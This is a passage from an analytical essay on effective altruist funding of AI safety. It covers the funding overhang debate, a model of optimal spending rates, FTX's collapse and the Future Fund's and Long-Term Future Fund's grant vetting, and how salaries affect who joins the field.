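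This calculation suits AI safety better than global health because it is based on spending the money mainly on employing members. Global health donors can buy more malaria nets through an existing charity without hiring another effective altruist, and can give cash to poor people almost without limit, but expanding research on AI risk requires researchers who understand the problem and grantmakers who can tell good research from bad. Todd therefore claimed an overhang only for longtermist work and community building, and thought it was less obvious in global health and, to a lesser extent, animal welfare.

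He also didn't think surplus money would be wasted, since donors could invest it or pay academics outside the movement. But they would miss the chance to fund unusually good projects that only people who shared the movement's outlook could run. He would typically have preferred one more capable grantmaker, research leader or founder to an extra $3 million a year in donations, and often to $10 million. Even with plenty of money available, many applicants could struggle to find work, because too few people could set up and manage the organisations that would employ them. There were perhaps 240 suitable junior and supporting jobs a year for about 1,000 members starting their careers.

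A year later, in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (Todd, 2022), Todd asked people to drop the term he had helped to popularise. He argued that more money is always useful, though less so as the amount grows, and that people should instead talk about the funding bar rising and falling. He said the bar for GiveWell's charities had fallen from about 10 times the value of cash transfers in 2015 to 7 times in 2021, and had then risen to 8. For longtermist work, he guessed that it had fallen from 10 units to 2, then risen to 3. On these figures, an extra dollar had lost about 30% of its value in global health by 2021 and 80% in longtermist work. Todd thought a twofold change in the bar would rarely alter a decision, but a fivefold or tenfold change often would.

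One reader complained that 80,000 Hours kept publicising a simple idea and then correcting it once people had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed and said earning to give had been the most damaging example. He doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the word "overhang".

### A model of how fast to spend on AI safety

A movement that cannot spend all its money well this year might be right to save the rest. On 24 October 2022, less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model for estimating the best rate of spending on AI safety. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of the money available for AI risk each year, and tentatively concluded that the rate should be at least 5% and in some cases as high as 35%.

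They imagined a single funder who controls all this money and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, turns out well. Each year the funder divides the money between three uses:

- **Research** builds up knowledge, skilled people and safe AI systems. About 3% of this stock goes out of date each year.
- **Influence** over AI developers comes from personal connections or from laws. It halves in under three years unless the funder renews it, and costs more as other groups compete for it.
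- **Savings** earn a return. Cook assumed 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5% over the next ten years.

Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work pointless. Multiplying the first two and adding up over all future dates gives the overall chance of success, before the discount.

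The arrival date matters because money still unspent when AGI arrives will have done nothing to prepare for it, apart from whatever the funder can spend in a last-minute rush. But diminishing returns are a reason to spend more slowly. Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending would produce only 1.23 times as much new research. By that estimate, spending $100 million in each of two years adds far more than spending $200 million in one, and a funder with enough time should spread the money out.

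The table shows the best average yearly rate for 2022 to 2030. "Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" 10% and "hard" 4%. Cook and Corlouer gave slightly different figures in different places for some hard cases, so the table shows these as ranges.

| Median arrival of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
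| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The best time to spend depends most on AGI's arrival date in the hard cases. If AGI is due by 2030, the funder has no time to save and must try to reach the steep part of the curve immediately. With 20 or 30 more years, the funder does better to let the money grow first.

Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the medium case with AGI due in 2030, by 15% with a 2040 date, and by under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 date. These increases are relative, so a 15% increase would turn a 20% chance into 23%. The spending rate hardly matters for someone who expects AGI late and thinks safety is very hard.

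Several of the assumptions could move the answer:

- A higher discount rate favours spending sooner, as do returns that diminish more slowly.
- Slower growth in the funder's wealth favours spending less each year, though still more than funders were spending at the time.
- A richer funder should spend a larger share, because it can afford to aim straight for the steep part of the curve. A poorer one should save.
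- A clear warning that AGI was about to arrive would let the funder spend some savings at the last minute. A year's warning and the ability to spend 20% of the money raised the value of the outcome by 56%.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each one, sometimes no more. He and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was that it represents research funded by others poorly, which matters most if AGI is a long way off. It also keeps the rate of diminishing returns constant. They believed that funders in 2022 lacked reviewers and scalable projects, and that early grants might ease both shortages. The model cannot represent this effect, which was MacAskill's reason for building the capacity to spend before deciding how much of it to use.

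The starting capital was a larger problem. Cook assumed that the movement had $32.3 billion, at least $4 billion of it for AI risk. Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of the total. In the model, halving the money cuts the value of the outcome by 31%, so losing his fortune would have reduced that value by roughly a third if the AI share shrank in proportion. Extra money therefore still had substantial value in the model, even though its makers thought funders were holding too much back. The growth rate also depended on his wealth. Without it, the movement's capital had grown by about 7% a year since 2015, close to the most pessimistic case that Cook and Corlouer tested. Even in that case, the best spending rate was higher than the actual one.

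On 29 November, after FTX's collapse, Cook added simulations that varied nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulations used few samples, but they are a better guide than the 35% figure, which applies only to someone confident that AGI is both near and hard to make safe. An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never gave a best rate above 5%, even with an early AGI arrival date.

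In a footnote to *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill had cited lower rates from a simple model by Phil Trammell, who studies patient giving (investing now to give more later). In the model, donors living at a moderately influential time should spend 2.4% of their resources a year, or 0.83% if their influence will stay about the same for 50 years and then fall permanently to a tenth. MacAskill said these numbers were only illustrative. Applied to the $4 billion for AI risk, they come to $96 million and $33 million a year, compared with $480 million at the 12% that Cook and Corlouer suggested for their middle case.

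The two approaches differ mainly over whether there is a deadline. MacAskill did not think a decisive moment was much more likely in the next decade than in 2072–82, so a dollar saved would probably still be useful. Cook and Corlouer built their model around a date after which saved money might no longer be useful. The movement's spending rate of about 1% already lay between Trammell's two figures, so those figures do not show that it was spending too little. MacAskill still wanted to give much more, partly because he thought community building was a very good investment. But he noted that enormous sums might be most useful later, for example to buy computing power just before AGI.

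### Two warnings before the collapse

Bitcoin had its worst first half-year ever in 2022. Harty (2022) linked this to rising interest rates and the failure of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, in *Crypto just suffered its worst first half ever. Now what?* A week later, *Crypto markets, EA funding and optics* (2022) warned that effective altruists were treating FTX's money as permanent. It said that if crypto crashed, the movement's reputation might suffer with Bankman-Fried's, and many good new projects would lose their funding and close. The post recommended supporting projects that could adjust quickly if the money ran out.

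One commenter thought that few good projects would have to end if the movement's crypto wealth disappeared. The commenter guessed that crypto made up 40% of the movement's wealth and that the movement was spending 2% to 3% of its wealth a year. The commenter concluded that other donors could keep spending at the current level, and the arithmetic was sound, since this would have taken between 3.3% and 5% of the remaining wealth a year. But the commenter treated separate donors as one fund, when the remaining donors had their own priorities and could decide that some of the projects that had lost funding were not worth supporting. The author replied that people whose wealth falls usually give less, whatever they could afford in theory.

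After FTX failed, readers returned to the post and called it prescient, and one admitted having dismissed it as another complaint about crypto. The post had predicted the danger of depending on a volatile fortune, but not how that fortune would vanish. Todd had also seen part of this danger in 2021, when he wrote that FTX's value could easily fall by 80% and advised effective altruists to avoid investments that would rise and fall with it.

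In September 2022, the head of Giving What We Can disputed that money was plentiful. *We're still (extremely) funding constrained* pointed out that the Against Malaria Foundation still had a funding gap, that GiveWell could not fully fund its top charities, and that no one could yet pay for the very large projects people were proposing. It acknowledged that some areas had plenty of earmarked money and too few people, but argued that these were narrow cases that did not describe the whole movement. A top AI safety laboratory could probably pay a good junior researcher more than the market rate, while jobs in global health paid less and attracted many applicants.

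Giving What We Can asks people to donate, so its head had a reason to resist the idea that donations were no longer needed. But in the post, its head agreed with Todd about where money was plentiful, and disagreed mainly with people who had extended his claim about longtermist work to effective altruism in general. Commenters suggested that someone choosing between a job and earning to give could ask particular organisations whether they would rather have the person or the money.

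### Funding after November 2022

Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's departing team expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients also had to return money they had already received. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how far to raise its bar for funding. It was raising the bar because other funders' money had disappeared, its own had shrunk with the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the number of people with good proposals was growing.

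Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, described the result in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023). He wrote that staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX's donors had made, and then asked how far down the list they could afford to go. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending would still have qualified, and another 30% would have under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best estimate of the total share that would have qualified was 55%.

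He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. Still, nearly half of a careful funder's longtermist spending no longer met its standard, so the abundance of money in 2021 and 2022 had greatly affected what got funded.

Open Philanthropy set its budget at roughly half the level that would use up its longtermist capital within 20 years. At a 5% return, that level is about 8% of the capital a year, so the budget was about 4%. This is at the bottom of the range from Cook's simulations, though Karnofsky used a different method. He had tried to estimate the value of each grant formally, but never got results he trusted more than his own informal judgement.

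Funding figures for AI safety alone are patchy because different estimates include different funders. Most of the figures below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the 2021 figure comes from Cook and Corlouer.

| Year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All spending on AI safety | About $9 million |
| 2019 | Effective altruist spending on AI safety | About $40 million |
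| 2021 | Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk | $80 million |
| 2022 | The Future Fund's AI safety grants, February to August | About $32 million, some perhaps never paid |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4 million) | About $80 million |

Open Philanthropy's figures for single years are misleading, because it often counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it awards the money. But they do not suggest that the field collapsed with FTX. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was still giving, and companies and governments had begun to pay for more of the work. AI companies were spending perhaps $32 million a year on their own safety teams, and in 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a new taskforce on advanced AI.

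Open Philanthropy's chief executive reported in March 2024 that its annual giving across all causes had also grown, nearly doubling in two years to more than $750 million (Berger, 2024). By 2025 it was around $1 billion, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, though unpublished grants make it hard to tell how much of this went to AI safety. That year the research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), about as much as the Future Fund had granted to the whole AI safety field in 2022.

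After 2022 the bar for longtermist grants rose, even though total giving fell only briefly. The number of good proposals had grown faster than funding, the reverse of what Todd had described in 2021.

### Whether it was reasonable to spend faster

FTX's collapse showed that much of the wealth was not real, but this does not settle whether people were wrong to recommend faster spending beforehand. They knew that the donors were giving away about 1% of their stated wealth each year and that the wealth was volatile. MacAskill thought the Future Fund might give $300 million in 2022, which would have been 1.3% of the fortune he credited to Bankman-Fried. If that fortune had then fallen by 80%, as Todd warned it could, $300 million would have been about 6% of what remained, still a reasonable rate in Cook's simulations. Someone who allowed for an ordinary crash could therefore still have supported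 more spending.

The risk of a crash should have affected the kind of spending more than the amount. A one-off research grant is safe once the recipient has the money and has done the work, but an organisation that hires ten people in the hope of a second grant remains at risk. A donor whose fortune might collapse therefore has some reason to give quickly but little reason to encourage others to rely on further grants. The July warning had recommended this kind of caution, which did not require anyone to suspect fraud.

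Spending quickly gets some use out of an honest fortune before it can shrink, but if the fortune depends on fraud, it means giving away money that may belong to other people, some of which grantees will later have to return. Nobody who argued for faster spending in 2022 allowed for this, and neither Todd's comparison nor the timing models could represent it.

Progress in AI since then has strengthened the case for having spent early. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, and if the date were earlier, it would be best to spend faster. In 2026 Berger told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Open Philanthropy's early bets on AI now looked "quite prescient". He was judging his own organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, but he was right that it had entered the field before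 most other funders.

### The money expected from AI companies

The claim that there would be more money than good uses for it returned in 2026, this time about much larger sums. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that three sources would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets: the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $220 billion; Anthropic's seven co-founders; and Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches. Donating between a tenth and about a quarter of those assets each year would come to $37 billion to $100 billion.

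Most of this is again paper wealth from stakes in a few companies. In January, Fortune (2026) put each Anthropic founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, an estimate that predated talks to value the company well above its previous $183 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% was then worth about $21 billion. If their stakes had kept pace with the company's rise to $1.5 trillion, the pledge would now be worth about $170 billion, though issuing new shares will have reduced that figure. A fall in AI share prices could reduce it just as quickly.

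This wealth is easier to verify than FTX's was, because Anthropic's shares now trade on a public market. Some of it is already cash, because in February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. But most staff shares were locked up until spring 2027, so the largest donations were still only expected in December 2026.

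Donors can also delay after they have formally given. Many are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. These accounts hold over $300 billion in America and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026), which warned that "later" could mean 12 months, 12 years or never. That average rate is far higher than the 1% that effective altruist donors were giving in 2021, but a donor who waits for better projects may pay out nothing for years.

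Opinions differ on whether charities could use the money if it came quickly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicted that the money would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it, since it could pay for the equivalent of 100 GiveWells. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a forum post, put the new giving at around $50 billion a year and raised the concern that too few projects were ready. A 2026 commentary in Fortune argued instead that America's 1.8 million nonprofits already used about $600 billion a year and did not need technologists to build a new system. On these figures, $50 billion would be an increase of about 8%, which seems manageable for charities as a whole.

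AI safety could not manage a large share of the money. Even 1% of $37 billion is $370 million a year, more than four times what the three funders in the table gave to the field in 2023. Some of that could go to proposals that fell below Open Philanthropy's bar in 2023 but that it had once thought worth funding. Some could go to organisations like FAR.AI, which have shown that they can grow, and researchers can always use more computing power. But new organisations also need founders, managers and people who can judge their work. Todd thought these people were the scarcest in 2021, and training more of them takes years.

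## Did funders check grants less carefully?

People who could judge AI safety projects were already scarce in 2022, and critics suspected that funders had coped by checking grants less carefully. Funders might be accepting too many applications, spending too little time on each, giving money to their friends, or never finding out what the money had bought. Any one of these could be true without the others. A fund that lowers its bar because it has more money will accept more applications, even if it reads each one as carefully as before. Another fund might reject nearly everyone after barely reading their applications.

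### What a 96% rejection rate measures

The funders' most quotable figure was the Future Fund's rejection rate in its open call. In a June 2022 update on the EA Forum, the fund reported funding 69 of over 1,700 applications, or 4%. Linch, who had started making grants part-time that January, had already warned against reading much into such rates. In a comment on *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), Linch pointed out that a funder can raise its rejection rate just by advertising to unsuitable people. Walmart in Washington, DC, reportedly rejected 97.4% of its job applicants in 2014, which doesn't show that it was choosier than the Future Fund.

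The fund had publicised the call with what it called a Twitter blitz, and most of the applications had little to do with its goals, so staff could reject them quickly. First reviewers scored about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of these more serious proposals, or roughly 61. It funded only about eight of the remaining 1,360 or so, which means the first reviewer's score decided most cases.

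The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety, accepted a much larger share of applications. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put it at 37% for January 2022 to April 2023, or 50% excluding applications that the fund dismissed at a glance. With the same exclusion, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported 54% for the second half of 2021 in *December 2021*, so the acceptance rate did not jump when the Future Fund's money arrived. It did rise over a longer period. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020 (16%) and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023 (30%).

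The fund also had a lower bar for a time. It raised the bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new one, assuming that reviewers' scores meant the same throughout. This is good evidence that plentiful money got weaker projects funded, but it isn't evidence of careless reviewing, because a careful reviewer in early 2022 would have approved those projects too.

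### Time spent on each application

Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, wrote to clarify its procedure because some people seemed to think it was roughly "YOLO #sendit". In his account, a staff member or regrantor first recommended a grant. Staff then looked for warning signs and, where necessary, discussed legal risks, bad publicity, harm to the community and interference with other funders. Technical experts gave their views if the subject called for it, a second staff member endorsed the grant, and someone else made an independent final check. Two people read each open-call application, and at least two additional experts read most of those the fund accepted.

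That is more checking than the critics had assumed, but it was quick. The FTX Future Fund named a team of four when it launched. If those four people had read all 1,700 applications twice in five working weeks without help, each would have done 34 readings a day. Over a dozen outside advisers helped, and the fund took longer on about 12% of applications, mostly the larger, later or more complicated ones.

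Much of the procedure was meant to avoid harm. Beckstead said the fund usually estimated cost-effectiveness only when staff disagreed about a large grant or a whole area, which was a minority of decisions. Otherwise, staff mostly considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plans were, and how fast the budget could sensibly grow. The commenter Michael St Jules objected that without written estimates, critics would have to guess the fund's reasoning before they could dispute it. Larks, who had made many such estimates for another grantmaker, had decided not to show them to applicants, partly because they factored in how competent the applicant seemed.

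Outsiders could check very little. Peter Wildeford noted that the Future Fund had not yet disclosed many of its grants, which made it hard to criticise them even anonymously. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said he was a bit confused about where the complaints about unspecified grants were coming from. A commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* suggested that worried readers test for themselves whether the bar for funding had fallen. Another replied that this would take inside knowledge that a busy funder might not want to share.

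Rejected applicants are well placed to notice a reviewer's mistake, but the Future Fund gave the vast majority of them no reasons. Bankman-Fried said it was impossible to give constructive feedback on thousands of applications. Ferenc Huszár doubted that a fund too busy to explain its decisions could make good ones on thousands of proposals in many fields within two weeks. Beckstead answered that larger grants got more time and that the open call was only one of several methods. He also feared that a few angry strangers would use badly worded feedback to embarrass or sue the fund. John Maxwell described a quicker method used by Triplebyte, a company that interviewed programmers. Interviewers ticked boxes, and each candidate received advice the company had written in advance. This took about 30 seconds per person, and the company found the fear of lawsuits overblown. Even Robert Wiblin, who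 had argued that proper feedback would badly slow the fund down, thought choosing a reason from a list would probably be fine.

The best inside account of these pressures is Linch (2022), *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*. New grantmakers tend to agonise over individual grants, and Linch came to think this was usually a mistake. Obviously good and obviously bad proposals need little time. Proposals near the bar are mostly just mediocre, and one deserves a long look only if it might do either a lot of good or a lot of harm and more investigation could reveal which.

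Suppose a $40,000 grant is equally likely to be 10% better or 10% worse than the fund's usual grants. Research that settled the question would be worth $2,000 on average, so spending ten hours on it would make sense only if the grantmaker could do no more than $200 worth of good per hour elsewhere. If the same grant were equally likely to do a net $400,000 worth of good or harm, the research would be worth $200,000, and weeks of work would be reasonable.

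Linch thought grantmakers usually had better uses for their time than giving feedback, such as finding excellent people who had not applied. Linch liked giving feedback, though, and was sad that people trying hard to improve the future did not get the attention they in some sense deserved. Rejected applicants also learned little about their ideas from the decision, because when a plausible proposal failed, it was usually because the grantmaker doubted that the applicant suited the project.

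The argument's weak point, which Linch acknowledged, is that it assumes the grantmaker has good judgement. Spending longer on each application is a poor way to test that judgement. Grantmakers learn how good it is from more experienced colleagues, from criticism, and from careful study of how past grants turned out. Michael Plant raised a related question in the comments. If the best grants stand out so clearly, different grantmakers should pick the same ones, and funders could give the work to people with more time. Nobody had measured how often grantmakers agreed.

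Workload figures from the Long-Term Future Fund suggest that time per application fell. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, its chair, Asya Bergal, posting as abergal (2023), recalled that the fund had five managers when she joined in 2020. Split evenly, that year's applications would have come to about 42 each. The fund listed nine managers in mid-2023, and the 878 applications it received in the year to March would have come to about 98 each. All the managers were part-time, generally working 3 to 10 hours a week. By default, one manager investigated an application and Bergal gave it a second look. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

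Bergal blamed herself for slow replies but had no particular reason to think that the grants had become worse. The overload also continued after FTX failed and funding fell. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, and each decision was harder because less money was available.

### Spreading the decisions among more people

In *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, posted on 4 April, MathiasKB (2022) worried less about tired reviewers than about similar ones. MathiasKB complained that about a dozen people were giving out hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they lived in the same places and knew the same people. They could not know everything, so they relied on shortcuts, such as whether a friend vouched for the applicant or whether the applicant had an impressive degree. Each shortcut is reasonable, but if every funder uses the same ones, the same good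 people will always miss out. MathiasKB compared funders to antivirus programs. If two programs each catch 90% of viruses and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 99%, but if they catch the same 90%, the second adds nothing.

Stefan Schubert replied that independent funders also give a harmful project more chances to be funded, which is the unilateralist's curse that Rosenfeld had worried about. If ten funders each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves it is 40%. Another commenter, evelynciara, suggested letting a central team veto obviously bad projects and leaving the rest to many different funders. A veto that caught four out of five dangerous projects would reduce the chance of such a project being funded from 40% to 8%.

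The Future Fund's regranting programme began with 20 regrantors in late February 2022 and grew to more than 100 by early April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors were supposed to use local knowledge that the fund's own staff lacked, and the fund checked their choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. It usually approved a grant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm.

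By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. The fund thought it would not have heard of most of these projects otherwise, and judged them about as good as its other grants. It also reported that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, measured by money, without deferring to the regrantor. But that figure is weak evidence about small grants to individuals, the kind that critics were worried about. Eleven large grants accounted for $23 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million, so the fund could have had doubts about every one of the small grants and still reported 80%.

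The way the fund paid regrantors could have worked against the programme's purpose. It paid them partly for the volume of their grantmaking, which gave them a reason to approve more grants. It also rewarded them when it later funded a project they had started, which gave them a reason to choose projects its staff would like instead of ones its staff would miss. But over half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, so the pay had not caused a general rush to spend.

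Regrantors' names were also private. A reader who asked for a list was told that, if it were public, people might flatter the regrantors, bombard them with requests, or study their blogs to invent the ideal proposal. But secrecy favours applicants who already know a regrantor, and the fund had no plans for another open call in the following months. MathiasKB liked the programme but felt "slightly queasy" that the existing grantmakers were choosing the new ones. The fund had tried to limit the existing grantmakers' influence by partly randomising who got a budget.

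### Conflicts of interest

A funder in a small field often knows the applicants personally. Linch at first withdrew from decisions over even slight connections, but found that this removed the person who knew most about the project and left a colleague to start from scratch. Linch then adopted what seemed to be the usual practice, in which grantmakers always withdrew for romantic partners, nearly always for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends. They only disclosed other relationships. Linch also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees.

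Those are sensible, but they depend on grantmakers reporting their own conflicts of interest, and outsiders had few ways to see how the rules were applied. The Future Fund gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill, a member of the fund's team, had co-founded. The centre was an obvious candidate for funding whoever made the decision, but readers of the fund's June update could not tell how the fund had handled his connection to it.

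Rebecca Kagan, a former manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, later described a broader problem that recusal rules do not address. Managers had little time, so they relied on their own networks and other people's impressions. Known applicants were much more likely to get money, and promising people from outside the movement were easy to miss. Kagan decided not to return to the fund, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision". None of this shows that favouritism increased in 2022, since nobody had measured it before then. If anything, it was a long-standing weakness that mattered more as the sums grew.

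### Later checks on the 2022 grants

The Future Fund had planned a systematic review of regranting after October 2022, but FTX collapsed first. No published review of a fair sample of that year's AI safety grants, from any funder, has come to light. What exists is a handful of partial checks:

- **Managers' own notes.** The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote about grants of their choosing. In June 2023 Linch had become more confused about the value of $200,000 for the prediction site Manifold Markets, because money was now scarcer, but was still broadly glad of it.
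- **An outside look at procedure.** Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) found that the same fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, but recorded its reasoning poorly and answered slowly. The researchers recommended it to donors. They spent about ten working days on each organisation, planning included, and did not trace what the 2022 grants had achieved.
- **One reader's search.** Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, browsed the fund's grants database out of curiosity and wrote up a single failure in detail.

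That failure was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 to a company called Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game about the stop button problem, the problem of building an AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it. Nearly two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The company had released only one other game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it. Nicolae chose this case because it involved a company rather than a private person, and mentioned numerous others, "many even worse", without naming them.

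The manager who had recommended the grant replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that they probably would not make it again. The grant was made at the peak of abundant funding, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find. But the manager argued that most early-stage projects end this way and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. A colleague believed the company had put in the promised hours. The fund had asked for reports every six months but had not paid in stages, and the colleague thought staged payments might have been wise.

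Other replies to *Review of Past Grants* discussed whether the idea had been good in the first place. *Universal Paperclips*, a well-made game about a runaway AI, attracted over 450,000 players in 11 days, but one of the fund's managers knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. The manager who had recommended the grant knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game, and thought that alone was probably worth more than $100,000.

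One commenter argued that hits-based giving can excuse a game that nobody plays, or research that leads nowhere, because no one can reliably predict those results. The excuse is much weaker when the game is never released. A funder that pays for a product should usually get one, and if many such grants produced nothing, the likely cause would be poor vetting.

Nicolae's search cannot show whether there were many failures. Someone who looks for failures among hundreds of speculative grants will find them, however good the funder is. Even a fair sample would provide little evidence about the rare successes that are supposed to justify the other grants. At the 1 in 100 success rate in MacAskill's example, a random sample of 50 grants has a 61% chance of containing no successes, and a sample would need about 300 grants to have a 95% chance of including one.

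The same sample would be far more informative about whether people did the work. If 10 of 50 grantees had delivered nothing, the true share would probably lie between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to distinguish an ordinary failure rate from a serious vetting problem. One commenter thought that 2% of a fund's grants would pay for an outside evaluation. That would be about $243,000 of the $12.2 million that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out from January 2022 to April 2023. A fund manager agreed that there should be more public reviews. The fund had already commissioned some such work but had been unhappy with the results.

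### Better vetting without much more time

The easiest remedy is to ask applicants for something they have already made. The Future Fund said in June 2022 that many proposals were too vague and that it found a first draft or prototype much more interesting than a description. The commenter who proposed "proof of novel work" in 2025 suggested a similar test. But the work has to be relevant. Lone Pine Games had finished a game before, and Nicolae thought this was probably its main qualification. A rough version of one level about the stop button would have been a better test of whether it could turn that problem into a game.

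Paying in stages limits the loss when a project stalls, but the Long-Term Future Fund's staff estimated that agreeing on the stages could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. The extra time seems worthwhile for a $100,000 product but excessive for a student's summer stipend. The fund was wary of demanding money back for disappointing work unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress at the start. It was much more willing to demand it back if someone had spent the grant on something else.

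More reviewers would help too, but people disagreed about what kind. Kagan wanted full-time managers with more time and less expertise. abergal had found that weaker evaluators sometimes missed a reason a grant would be very good or very bad, so she had to reread the whole application herself. Joel Becker suggested training junior staff to spot possible harm and sending only the risky cases to a senior colleague. This would save scarce senior staff time for the grants where Linch thought a long investigation could be worthwhile.

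Grantmakers who wrote advice for newcomers in 2026 still put finding excellent projects ahead of scrutinising borderline ones. Moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funding bar to one ten times as good gains $9 million worth of good, whereas refusing $1 million to a project half as good as the bar gains $500,000 worth. They also warned about the winner's curse, in which funders tend to pick proposals they have overrated because they pick the ones that look best to them. The risk is greater when other well-informed funders have already declined the proposal. They were less strict about small grants, advising funders to approve a project and move on if it looks great and the worst plausible result is little worse than losing the money.

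## Do higher pay and easier grants change who joins?

Funders can only choose among the people who apply, however carefully they read applications. Defenders of the spending expected better pay and easier grants to attract able people who would otherwise have gone to technology companies. Critics expected them to attract people who cared less about the work, but the spending could have attracted both groups.

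In the model in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013), a person takes a job if its pay, plus the value they place on doing that kind of work, is more than they could get elsewhere. Suppose an AI safety organisation pays $80,000. An engineer with a $150,000 offer from a technology company will join only if working on the cause is worth at least $70,000 a year to them. If the organisation raises its pay to $130,000, the cause needs to be worth only $20,000, so engineers of that ability who join will be less committed on average. But the organisation can now also hire a more able engineer who could earn $200,000 elsewhere and values the cause at $70,000, the same minimum that applied to engineers with $150,000 offers under the old salary.

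In the model, the effect of higher pay on applicants' average commitment depends on how commitment relates to ability in the population. If the two are unrelated, higher pay lowers average commitment. If more committed people are also sufficiently more able, higher pay raises the average of both. So the model can't settle the dispute without evidence about real applicants.

### Salaries and impressions in 2022

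A commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* noticed that mid-level jobs at Redwood Research paid more than the director's job at Animal Charity Evaluators. The commenter was mainly worried about the effect on people already in the movement. Someone willing to work on either cause would probably take the better-paid job, so AI safety might draw capable people away from animal welfare.

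Another commenter thought salaries should reflect how much the movement valued people's work, but objected that they mostly reflected which causes had rich donors and which employers were competing with technology companies. If so, a high salary is partly a result of the job market for programmers, and a student could mistake it for evidence that the work is important. One person who had worked for both longtermist funders and funders of work on present-day problems said the longtermists wanted faster growth even at a higher cost, while the others were more frugal.

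One commenter attributed the disagreement to two ideas of what the community was for. If it is a support network for people who feel burdened by the world's problems, high salaries seem pointless, since the most committed would give the extra money away and others might join for the pay. But high salaries make sense for a project to recruit the rest of the world, because they let it approach people who feel pressure to earn well. The commenter loved the first idea but leaned towards the second. Someone else objected that many committed people would keep most of the extra money, so keeping a good salary is poor evidence that a person does not care.

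Higher pay might also not change who joins. One commenter feared that organisations would pay the same people more for the same work. Another worried that higher salary expectations would make new organisations harder to start, because founders would need to raise more money before hiring anyone.

The personal accounts from 2022 are compatible, because they concern different people. Higher pay could persuade some of the job candidates who had asked Ben West why the pay was not higher, and attract some of the new student organisers whom Ben Jamin trusted less. It could also upset the low-paid staff whom Habryka had seen grow resentful, an effect that an employer who counts only new applicants would miss. The most direct evidence that people followed the money was Rosenfeld's report of paid organisers who doubted longtermism. But nobody in the debate had compared people who saw a generous offer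 with similar people who saw a modest one.

### Three recruitment experiments

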